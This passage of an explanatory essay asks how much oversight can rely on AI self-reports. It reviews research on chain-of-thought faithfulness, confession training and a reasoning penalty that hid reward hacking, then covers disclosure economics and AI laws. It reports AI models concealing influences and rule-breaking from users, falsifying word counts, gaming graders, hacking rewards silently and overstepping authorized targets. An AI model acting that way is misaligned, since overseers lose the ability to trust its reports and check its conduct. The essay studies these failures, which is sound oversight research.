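*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. The five text hints changed the answer to that option in 10,276 cases. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the written reasoning as acknowledging reliance on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

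The kind of hint had a large effect:

| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

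The models more often disclosed hints that involved breaking or gaming the rules than hints that put social pressure on them. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Written reasoning may therefore be more useful for detecting cheating than for detecting deference to an expert.

The lowest rate in the table may be too low. Each model answered each version of a question only once, so some answers could have changed by chance, in which case the model had no influence to report. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, changed 186 answers. If chance also caused 186 of the 650 changes in the first row, and the model acknowledged the hint in none of them, the rate for the rest would be about 50%.

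A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer misses most of the disclosures.

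### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young measured an acknowledgment rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the two studies counted acknowledgments by different standards, and the company hosting the model may have updated it.

The standard alone can change the result considerably. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of them. Having a panel of AI judges review the cases without a keyword raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, applying a stricter test, found an acknowledgment in 69.7%.

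For the professor hint, the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases Claude Sonnet 4 did not classify the professor's view as a stated reason for the answer. For example, a model's reasoning might include the professor's opinion and a plan to solve the problem independently, then reach the professor's answer. The two methods also ranked the 12 models differently, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other.

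A mention in the reasoning may be enough for a reader who wants to find out what information reached the model, because they can follow it up, but not for one who wants to know why the model chose D.

### Reasons left out and reasons made up

An explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test does not distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones. A model's computation is spread over many parts working at once, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave things out.

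Researchers ran a second test on explanations that had failed the hint test. They replaced the written reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would show that the reasoning had contributed to it. In many settings more than 20% of the failed explanations passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. A professor's opinion that the answer is D might lead a model to write arguments for D, and those arguments might then lead it to answer D. The written reasoning would have helped cause the answer, even though it omits where the arguments came from.

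Zaman and Srivastava also had small models answer the same question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint reached almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the increase as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But an overseer usually has only one explanation. If each explanation has just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 independent explanations will mention it about 90% of the time. For hints hidden in tags or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference.

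In other cases, a model gives a false account of how it reached its answer, rather than just an incomplete one. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that it had worked backward from the hint and produced the 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

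A model can also correct a mistake without writing the correction down. In another example from Barez and colleagues, the reasoning gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 in a later step without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would have got a different answer from the model's.

Some of a model's computation never appears in the text it writes, so even a complete record of that text leaves out part of the work. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether models do better when the prompt contains filler, which adds no information but gives the model more text to process before it answers. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another.

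### Influences that reach an agent through its tools

In most hint experiments, the hint is in the user's message, but emails, notes and web pages that an agent reads may also sway it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received evidence of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in a tool result. Some versions gave a plain summary of the user's views, and others gave raw material, such as emails or a browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

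For answers that matched the user's preference, the researchers measured how often the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to that preference. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the message, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. The difference in rates between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

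For an overseer, the important quantity is how often a model goes along with a preference silently:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 30% of those state the decision, the model silently adopts the preference in 35% of all cases. All 15 models silently adopted preferences more often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the message. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 percentage points for any model.

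This design is weaker than the standard hint experiment in one way. The standard experiment counts only answers that changed to the hinted option, while Gema and colleagues counted any answer that took the user's side, provided the model had been noncommittal without evidence of the user's views. Across the models, 43% to 58% of answers matched the user's side in each condition. Each question had two sides, so some of these matches could be coincidence, and in those cases the model had no tailoring to disclose. If material from tools influences models less than the user's own words do, coincidence would account for a larger share of the matches in the tool condition, which would explain some of the gap.

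The researchers also had AI monitors check transcripts for tailoring. Adding the written reasoning helped the stronger monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the evidence was in the user's message. The reasoning helped this monitor least with agents that do much of their reading through tools, which are the agents companies are most likely to want to monitor automatically.

### Reports about a model's inner state

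The prompt and the answer are not enough to check a model's description of its own processing. Barez and colleagues report a case in which researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table, which supplied the approximate result of adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup table.

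The model described the method that schools teach and that text about arithmetic usually describes. Someone who had never examined the model would have guessed the same method. To show that a model has privileged access to its own state, a researcher would have to find that it describes that state better than an equally informed outsider.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can report on their own internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Someone reading only the conversation could not have known the answer. The model also had to report the thought before the concept appeared in its own text, since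 otherwise it could have inferred the answer from what it had written.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time in the best setting, and it almost never claimed to notice one when Lindsey had planted nothing. A positive report is therefore strong evidence of a planted concept, but no report is very weak evidence that there isn't one. The model reports nothing in nearly all cases without a planted concept and in about 80% of cases with one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.25.

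Song, Hu and Mahowald's 2025 study of grammar found no such access in ordinary processing. The two results are compatible because Lindsey added a strong artificial signal, whereas the differences in the grammar study were small and natural. Noticing a disturbance is also easier than explaining a decision, so a model that sometimes detects a planted concept may still be unable to describe how it adds two numbers.

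An overseer who asks an agent how certain it was or what it was trying to do is asking about its ordinary processing, and the evidence that agents have privileged access to that processing is weak.

### Reports of completed work

A model's reports of what it did are the easiest to check, because the work leaves traces outside the model. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) gives a simple example. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure, and it settled for an approximation. It then put a number after each sentence, as if it had counted the words. The first three sentences are labeled 12, 18 and 12, but in the text OpenAI published they have 11, 19 and 20 words.

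OpenAI marks the user's request as a translation, so the original counts may have been different, but the model later admitted that it had not met the requirement. OpenAI describes the labels as an attempt to trick the grader, and a person or program that trusted them would have accepted the letter.

Agents can misreport their actions as well as their results. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent built from an official tutorial by Google and Kaggle, a data science site. When a tool returned something unexpected, the agent broke an explicit rule in its instructions and concealed this in its message to the user. Its written reasoning showed that it had recognized the rule, considered refusing the task, and thought about what an evaluator could see. This single case doesn't show how often agents do this.

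The same model wrote the message to the user and the reasoning in the same run, and the reasoning was much more accurate. The hint experiments show that models often leave influences out of their reasoning, so a chain of thought with no sign of misconduct is weak evidence of good conduct. But they don't give a reason to dismiss the reasoning here, because a written plan to conceal something is hard to explain innocently.

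Even so, the better check is a log kept by the software that runs the agent's tools, not one written by the agent, which would be another self-report. The software's log records which commands ran and what they returned, regardless of what the agent later writes about them.

### Training a model to confess

A model that writes false word counts may do so because training rewarded answers that looked right. OpenAI tried to get accurate reports by rewarding them separately. After answering, the model is told to write a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgments. A second AI model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets another for admitting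 it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess when it had broken an instruction, then gave it tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4% of cases.

That figure is easy to misread. OpenAI counts the cases in which both things happened, so the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke an instruction:

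| Cases with a violation | Cases with an unconfessed violation | Share of violations not confessed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4% | 9% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 22% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 44% |

The numbers in the rows are invented, apart from the 4.4%. They show why a low false-negative rate is more impressive on tests that provoke a lot of misbehavior, as these were meant to, than in everyday use.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the weak scorer in its answers, so they appeared to improve while getting worse. Its confessions became more accurate, even though it could have deceived the same scorer there too, and by the end of training it confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story with evidence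 to support it. If so, the method should work less well on tasks where a false story is easy to tell and hard to check.

OpenAI attributes nearly all the missed violations to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realize it had made a mistake. That is reassuring about the model's intentions, but a user who relies on the confession is still misinformed. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it has backed up a database will not report the failure.

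Confessions also need not involve privileged access. The model can read the whole conversation when it writes its confession, and another model could count the words in the letter just as well. OpenAI compared the trained model with one trained the same way but without confessions. Comparing it with an equally capable outsider reading the same transcript would show whether a confession adds anything to an ordinary review.

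OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that it used little computation and data. The results come from the company that built the method. Still, the results suggest that a model can learn to report its own violations more accurately even while its answers get worse.

### A penalty that changed the report

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google unintentionally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, to a model's written reasoning during training. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

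The accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes how Google estimated the effect by analyzing a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

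If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the figures work out as follows for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Hacking had risen by about a quarter, and the number of silent hacks had roughly quadrupled. An overseer who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

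Google also examined a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first one. The comparison is not evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since a model may find more loopholes as training continues even without the penalty.

This was one small run, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models. But it shows that pressure on a report can change the report without improving the conduct it describes. The reasoning still mentioned 64% of the hacks at the end of the run, so it was still somewhat useful, but fewer mentions no longer indicated that the model was hacking less.

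## How incentives, penalties and audits affect accuracy

Google's accidental penalty changed what a model wrote about its shortcuts, and penalties can also change what people write about their products. Since the 1980s, economists have studied when someone who knows the truth has a reason to tell it. Their answer is that it depends mostly on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's and on whether the listener can check the claim.

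### When a statement is free and nobody can check it

Economists call such a statement *cheap talk*. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled a well-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's decision that affects them both. They found that the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

Suppose a developer knows a tool's quality, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A customer wants to rely on the tool to exactly that degree, but the developer wants the customer to rely on it 10 points more. If customers believed exact figures, the developer of a 60-point tool would report 70. Customers would learn to subtract 10, developers would add more, and the figures would soon carry no information about quality.

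A less precise report can stay truthful. If developers call tools that score below 30 out of 100 "basic" and all others "good", customers will rely on a basic tool as if it scored 15 and a good one as if it scored 65, the middle of each range. The developer of a 20-point tool wants customers to rely on it as if it scored 30. Customers would rely on it 15 points less than that if it were called "basic" and 35 points more if it were called "good", so the developer truthfully calls it "basic".

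The number of grades that can survive shrinks as the two sides' interests move apart:

| Extra reliance the developer wants | Most grades that can stay truthful |
|---|---|
| None | No limit |
| 2 points | 5 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, so the grade carries no information |

A programmer who documents a function for colleagues is near the top of this table, because both sides want it called correctly. A developer who earns money from every call to a tool may want as many calls as possible, however good the tool is. In this simple model, all such developers would choose whichever description attracts the most calls, so customers could learn nothing about a tool's quality from its description.

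### When silence should count as bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately reached a more hopeful conclusion by assuming instead that listeners can verify what they are told. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that a speaker in these models can therefore withhold information but can't lie.

In a hypothetical market, four AI models score 90, 80, 70 and 60 on a test, and each developer can publish a score that anyone can verify. If nobody publishes, customers expect each model to score the average, 75. The top two models scored higher than that, so their developers publish. Customers now expect 65 from the remaining two, so the developer of the 70-point model publishes as well. Customers can then work out the last model's score even if its developer publishes nothing, so all four scores become known without a law requiring disclosure.

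The argument needs several premises:

- The developer knows the result.
- Publishing and proving it costs almost nothing.
- Nobody can get away with publishing a false result.
- Customers know that the developer has a result, and they agree on which results are better.
- Customers assume the worst about anything missing.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the last premise in a laboratory game that satisfied the others. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more if the guess was accurate, and the first player earned more if it was high. In theory, everybody with a number above 1 should reveal it.

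In practice, the first players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, because many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. First players withheld more when they expected guessers to be more trusting, and their expectations were accurate on average. Guessers trusted too much when they did not get repeated feedback. Customers seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out what an unpublished test would have shown.

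The other premises often fail outside the laboratory too. Z.ai published nothing about its model's resistance to hijacking, yet the model withstood every public attack that CAISI tried, so a customer who assumed the worst would have been wrong. Many app developers don't know what the third-party code in their apps sends. And a developer can publish a false privacy label, at least for a while. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. Most self-descriptions fall between them because their authors can lie but may face consequences later.

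### Privacy seals on websites

An outside body could make a claim easier to verify by checking it on everyone's behalf. Whether that helps depends on how carefully the body checks. In the 2000s, the company TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal to display. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared the sites that had the seal with the others in a set of about half a million popular sites.

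The judgments about trustworthiness came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. It gave each form it found a fresh email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman ran the same comparison for a rival seal, BBBOnLine's:

| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
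|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal's likelihood ratio was about 0.45, so seeing it should have slightly lowered a visitor's trust in the site. One seal holder was Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without consent and to be disguised as a printer driver to prevent removal.

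Edelman explains the result by *adverse selection*, in which an offer attracts the customers the seller least wants, as when people who expect to fall ill buy the most health insurance. A famous shop gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, while a dubious site may gain a lot. Strict checks would make the seal harder for dubious sites to get, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, so both kinds of site could get it by filling in forms and paying up to $7,999 a year.

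TRUSTe also had little short-term reason to be stricter, because its income came from the sites it certified. It had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. Both accounts can be true, since a site may improve in order to get a seal and still be worse than the average site that never applied. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured things like spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict. The study shows that the seal was a poor guide to what visitors cared about, but not that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. (Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and disclosed this.)

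Another possible explanation is that sites with forms and downloads are more likely both to buy a seal and to fail an automatic test. Edelman repeated the comparison using only those sites, and the result for TRUSTe was smaller but still statistically significant.

BBBOnLine examined its applicants more closely, which may be why its members did better. But that result is based on three bad sites and is not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads, members did worse by the published estimate. The closer examination was also slow. BBBOnLine reported issuing only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the program to new applicants.

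### When lying doesn't pay

A penalty can deter a false statement even if nobody checks most statements. Somebody who cares only about money will lose by lying if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the lie

If a false claim has a 10% chance of being detected, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to make lying unprofitable on average. If the claim would bring in $5 million in profit, a $20 million fine has an expected cost of only $2 million, so lying is still profitable. If an audit raised the chance of detection to 50%, the same fine would have an expected cost of $10 million, which is more than the profit.

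Some false claims are much easier to detect than others. Researchers can catch an app sending an undeclared device identifier by recording its traffic, but they can't see whether the company that receives the identifier deletes it. A fine large enough to deter companies from hiding the transfer may be far too small to deter them from lying about deletion.

The penalty in this formula includes lost customers and lawsuits as well as fines. However large it is, it can only influence people who know that their statement is false. It has no effect on a developer who doesn't know that a subscription package sends device identifiers, or on a maintainer who hasn't noticed that the documentation is out of date. Punishing honest mistakes as well would give these people a reason to check, but also a reason to say as little as possible.

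### What the new AI laws punish

Three American states have passed similar laws for developers of the most powerful AI models. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, which can be part of a system card.

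The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The ban would not normally cover a false score on a coding test or a false description of an agent's tool.

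New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *S. 8828*, contains the same ban in almost the same words. Both laws exempt a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances, so good faith alone does not protect a developer who failed to check a statement despite an obvious reason to do so.

According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement that developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act closely follows the other two states' definitions and structure, so Illinois's act probably includes their ban on false statements. A summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, lists the same maximum penalties as New York's law.

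The European Union's AI Act relies more on self-assessment. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Makers of most "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, will judge for themselves whether their systems meet the Act's requirements. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone those requirements from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act provides for fines on companies that give regulators incorrect or misleading information, a narrower rule than a ban on misleading the public.

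| Law | Applies from | Penalty for false statements | Routine check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | None by outsiders |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | None by outsiders |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | Probably the same as New York's | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
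| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | For misleading regulators, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Mostly by the developer |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 | For misleading regulators, up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies | By the developer |

The American fines are small by the deterrence formula. At a 10% chance of detection, a $1 million fine deters only lies worth less than $100,000, and the companies concerned each take in more than $500 million a year. An earlier version of California's bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later California Legislature analysis records amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption.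 The EU's fines grow with a company's turnover, so they could deter much larger lies, but only lies told to regulators.

The state laws do more to enforce developers' promises than to ensure that their factual statements are accurate. A large developer can be fined for violating its own framework, so a sentence in it such as "we test every model for this risk before release" becomes a commitment. But the developer still chooses most of the wording, and a vague promise is harder to break. New York's law is somewhat stricter than California's on this point because it requires developers to describe their approach "in detail".

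The ban on false statements may also discourage developers from volunteering information. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Companies must still publish the required summaries, but they can cut the parts of a system card that no law requires.

These laws partly address drift. In California and New York, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a new report when it substantially modifies a model. New York can also penalize a company $1,000 for each day it leaves false information uncorrected in a separate filing, but that filing covers matters like the company's owners and addresses, not its models' behavior.

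### What an audit can add

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois audits with laws that rely on developers' own documents. Unlike penalties for lying, audits can catch honest mistakes and drift from documented practice, because an auditor compares the document with what the company does, regardless of intent.

Dubious companies can be overrepresented among those that apply for TRUSTe's seal. Illinois's audits avoid this problem because every large developer must be audited. They share the seal's other problem, though, because the developer hires the auditor, and an auditor known to be strict may lose business to a more lenient one. Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes, which would give them a reason to be strict.

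The audits also assess compliance with the law. Even if an auditor confirms that a company ran every test it promised in its framework, the model could still behave differently for customers than it did in the tests.

### Comparing a claim with a measurement

False claims about ordinary performance fall under general consumer law. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Commission cited independent testing in which the tool was right about 53% of the time on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The Commission said the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, so the case resembles the model cards whose scores did not carry over to other kinds of text.

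Workado settled. The Commission did not fine the company, but its order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, and breaking the order would expose it to fines. A company that expects this outcome risks little beyond its reputation the first time it exaggerates.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that July. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint's heading cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

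According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. If so, the company may have believed its own assurances, and a penalty for lying would not have made them more accurate, though continuous monitoring by someone outside the test team might have.

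## How much weight oversight should give to self-description

If OpenAI did believe its own assurances about the July test, it was sincere and, on California's account, still wrong. An overseer, meaning anyone who decides whether to install, call or release a component, faces that possibility with every self-description. The argument for giving an unchecked assurance little weight runs as follows:

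1. Descriptions and behavior often disagree.
2. Whoever wrote the description often didn't know how the component behaves, or had an interest in making it look good.
3. The reader usually can't check.
4. So an unchecked assurance should move a decision only a little.

Each step has a serious objection, and the objections narrow the conclusion.

### Accurate descriptions can still be weak evidence

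Many descriptions are accurate. About 87% of the MCP tools that Shi and colleagues audited matched their descriptions, and the reference specifications in the OASIS tests were right on about 95% of the claims they addressed. A programmer who treated all such documents as worthless would waste a lot of time.

But an accuracy rate, like a mismatch rate, doesn't measure how informative a description is. If 90 of the 100 tools in a store never send files off the user's computer, and a template puts the line "runs locally" on all 100, the line is accurate for 90% of the tools but doesn't help anyone find the other ten.

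### What an honest author could have known

Most errors look innocent, which counts against the second premise. Wu and colleagues judged that 81% of the deviations they classified were oversights, and most of the Android apps that declared unnecessary permissions in 2011 had only one extra. This is a good reason not to treat a mismatch as proof of fraud.

Knowing whether an author is dishonest or mistaken also helps an overseer predict where the errors will be. A dishonest author has most reason to lie about what matters most to the reader, while an honest one makes mistakes about things they had no reason to check. Somebody who writes a PDF converter knows that it converts PDFs, but may not know what data its analytics package sends. So it makes more sense to ask whether the author was in a position to know each claim than to trust or distrust the whole document. This test has exceptions,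 since the most common error in Shi and colleagues' audit was to claim functions that the tool lacked. Most of an AI model's claims about its general tendencies fail the test, because the model predicts them no better than an outsider does.

### When nobody needs to check

The third premise fails for some descriptions. Android checks a permission every time an app uses it, so the reader doesn't have to. A coding agent's report is often easy to check. Outsiders can also check a description on everyone's behalf, which may be why severe mismatches are mostly absent among the most popular MCP servers.

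Admissions are an exception to the fourth step, since they are usually stronger evidence than denials even when nobody checks them. The argument above holds only for unchecked, unenforced statements in the component's favor, which should affect a decision only slightly. It doesn't apply to a permission list that the system enforces, or to a test score that an outsider has reproduced.

| Self-description | Who writes it | Who checks it | Dominant error | What it is good for |
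|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission list | Developer | The operating system on Android; often nobody for agent skills | Too many permissions where the system enforces the list; omissions are common where it doesn't | Ruling out access, if enforced |
| Privacy label | Developer | Usually nobody before publication | Missing data, much of it sent to other companies | Learning what the developer admits to collecting |
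| API documentation | Developer, or software that reads the code | Programmers who run into an error | Omissions and outdated statements | Writing a first version of a program, then testing it |
| Tool description | Developer | Often nobody | Functions the tool lacks; undisclosed side effects | Finding candidates for a job |
| Model card | Developer | Sometimes outside evaluators | Missing tests, and scores that don't carry over to other tasks | Choosing which tests to repeat |
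| Self-report | The AI model | Researchers, occasionally | Answers that would fit most models | Leads to investigate, especially admissions |

The table omits mismatch rates because the studies counted different things, so a ranking by those rates would mostly reflect differences in their methods.

### Three assurances from one source

In an invented example, an overseer has to judge 1,000 components, of which 800 are safe. Developers give an assurance of safety for 90% of the safe components and 45% of the unsafe ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. The overseer also has a test, which 95% of the safe components and 10% of the unsafe ones pass.

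| Evidence | Safe components with this evidence | Unsafe components with this evidence | Chance that one of them is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| One assurance | 720 | 90 | 89% |
| Three independent assurances | 583 | 18 | 97% |
| One assurance, copied twice | 720 | 90 | 89% |
| A passed test | 760 | 20 | 97% |

One assurance is useful because it roughly halves the risk, from 20% to 11%. Three independent assurances would lower it as much as the test does, but documents about the same component are rarely independent.

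For example, the model card for an agent that tidies up files might include the claim that it never deletes anything outside the project folder. The developer copies that sentence into the tool description and into the instructions the model reads at the start of every conversation. When a user asks the agent whether it would ever delete other files, the agent repeats the sentence. If the card is wrong, the tool description and the agent's answer are wrong too, so all three should count as one piece of evidence. An overseer who multiplied the ratios for all three would put the risk at 3% when it is really 11%.

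A tool description copied from another document repeats any mistake in it, so their agreement is not additional evidence that either is correct. One way to catch this is to ask whether comparing the two would have revealed a mistake in the original. It might have if a second person had written the description after reading the code.

Whether 89% is good enough depends on the stakes. On average, approving a component pays if:

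odds that it is safe > harm if it is unsafe ÷ benefit if it is safe

The odds start at 4 to 1, and one assurance raises them to 8 to 1. So the assurance changes the decision only when the possible harm is between four and eight times the benefit. Below that range the overseer would approve the component anyway, and above it the assurance isn't enough. A passed test raises the odds to 38 to 1, so it changes the decision over a much wider range.

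### How a test can lose its value

The test is that informative only because 90% of the unsafe components fail it. Suppose half of the unsafe components misbehave only in situations the test never creates. Those components pass as often as safe ones do, so about 53% of unsafe components pass, and the likelihood ratio falls from 9.5 to 1.8. A pass then raises the chance of safety to 88%, slightly less than the developer's word did.

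The simplest way for a test to miss a behavior is for the code behind it not to run during the test. An app may contain a feature that works only after a purchase, which the Vision Pro tests did not cover, or a job that runs only on the first of the month. Reading the code can reveal such branches. An AI model has no comparable list of branches, so its testers have to guess which inputs matter.

Catching rare failures also takes many runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which Astra, then the company's most capable public model, continued real conversations from 54,218 past coding tasks. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehavior, a category that includes deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of them (0.063%). At that rate, a tester who ran 500 tasks would have a 73% chance of seeing no serious misbehavior.

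Tests also differ from real use in their details. When OpenAI announced Astra, it reported a new test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0%.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran a different test, placing Astra in simulated hacking exercises where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. According to the system card, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The developer's 0% and UK AISI's 12% can both be right, but a customer can't tell from either figure which test conditions are closer to their own.

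Sometimes the tested product isn't quite the one customers use. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came with safeguards that could pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in a set of benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so evaluators had to choose whether to score the model alone or the combination. Independent evaluators could not test the related Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

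### Models that recognize a test

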